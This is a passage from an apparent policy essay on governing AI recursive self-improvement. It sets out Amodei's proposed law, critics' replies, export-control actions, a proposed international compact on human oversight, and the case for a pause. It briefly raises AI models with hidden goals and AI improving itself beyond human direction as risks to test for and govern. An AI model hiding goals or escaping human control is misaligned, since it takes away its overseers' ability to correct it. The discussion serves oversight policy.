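A legal limit would need to bind companies that don't volunteer. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei discusses at length how to align AI, but not how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only large laboratories could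 afford to follow would protect them from new competitors.

That second objection is less persuasive against a waiting period than against paperwork. A wait sets back the leader more than a small company far from the frontier, and the rule could exempt the small company. The objection about regulators is harder to answer, because an agency that could extend a wait indefinitely would have great power over a very valuable industry.

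### What governments have done

The American government has shown that it can act quickly, even without a licensing law for AI. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. But withdrawing a model from the market doesn't necessarily stop its maker from using it, and the research loop runs inside the company, often on models that aren't on sale.

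Amodei's proposed legislation would cover that case. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block either step. The proposal would also require independent testing and give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. He also thinks the laboratories have not fully kept their promises of employee-like access, because companies have methods to protect even when they have nothing else to hide. The redactions in METR's report partly support this view.

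International action is slower. On 30 November, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He intends to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in the same year. If the group is right, governments would still be negotiating the principle of human control while companies were passing the point it was meant to cover. A compact would also need some way to verify what happens inside a laboratory.

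### The argument over a pause

Zvi thinks fast self-improvement would probably end in catastrophe and wants nobody to build such systems. Christiano favours a pause. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that full autonomy in AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). He worries mainly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and the research accelerates as AI does more of it. Davidson, who is less certain of catastrophe than Zvi, told Transformer that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks emerge.

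A pause would buy time for work that people can't easily speed up, such as testing whether a model has hidden goals. Anthropic's threshold gives this argument some support. If a company with full access to its own data realises only afterwards that it has accelerated, it can't count on noticing the next acceleration in time, so a margin of safety has to come from slowing down beforehand.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, points to the benefits of AI, and believes that Anthropic can build it safely and would stop if it could not. Zvi replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he expects to notice in time that it was no longer safe. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, the disagreement is mostly about verification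 and diplomacy, and if not, competition with authoritarian states isn't his deciding reason for opposing a pause.

A developer that pauses alone can delay the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would have three months. American laboratories pausing together would have longer. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. A joint American pause might buy more time than that if Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American models, because they would have nothing new to copy. Zvi similarly questions how far China would push the frontier by itself. But a lead measured while both sides are racing is an unreliable guide to how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped, especially if the follower were close to its own threshold for acceleration.
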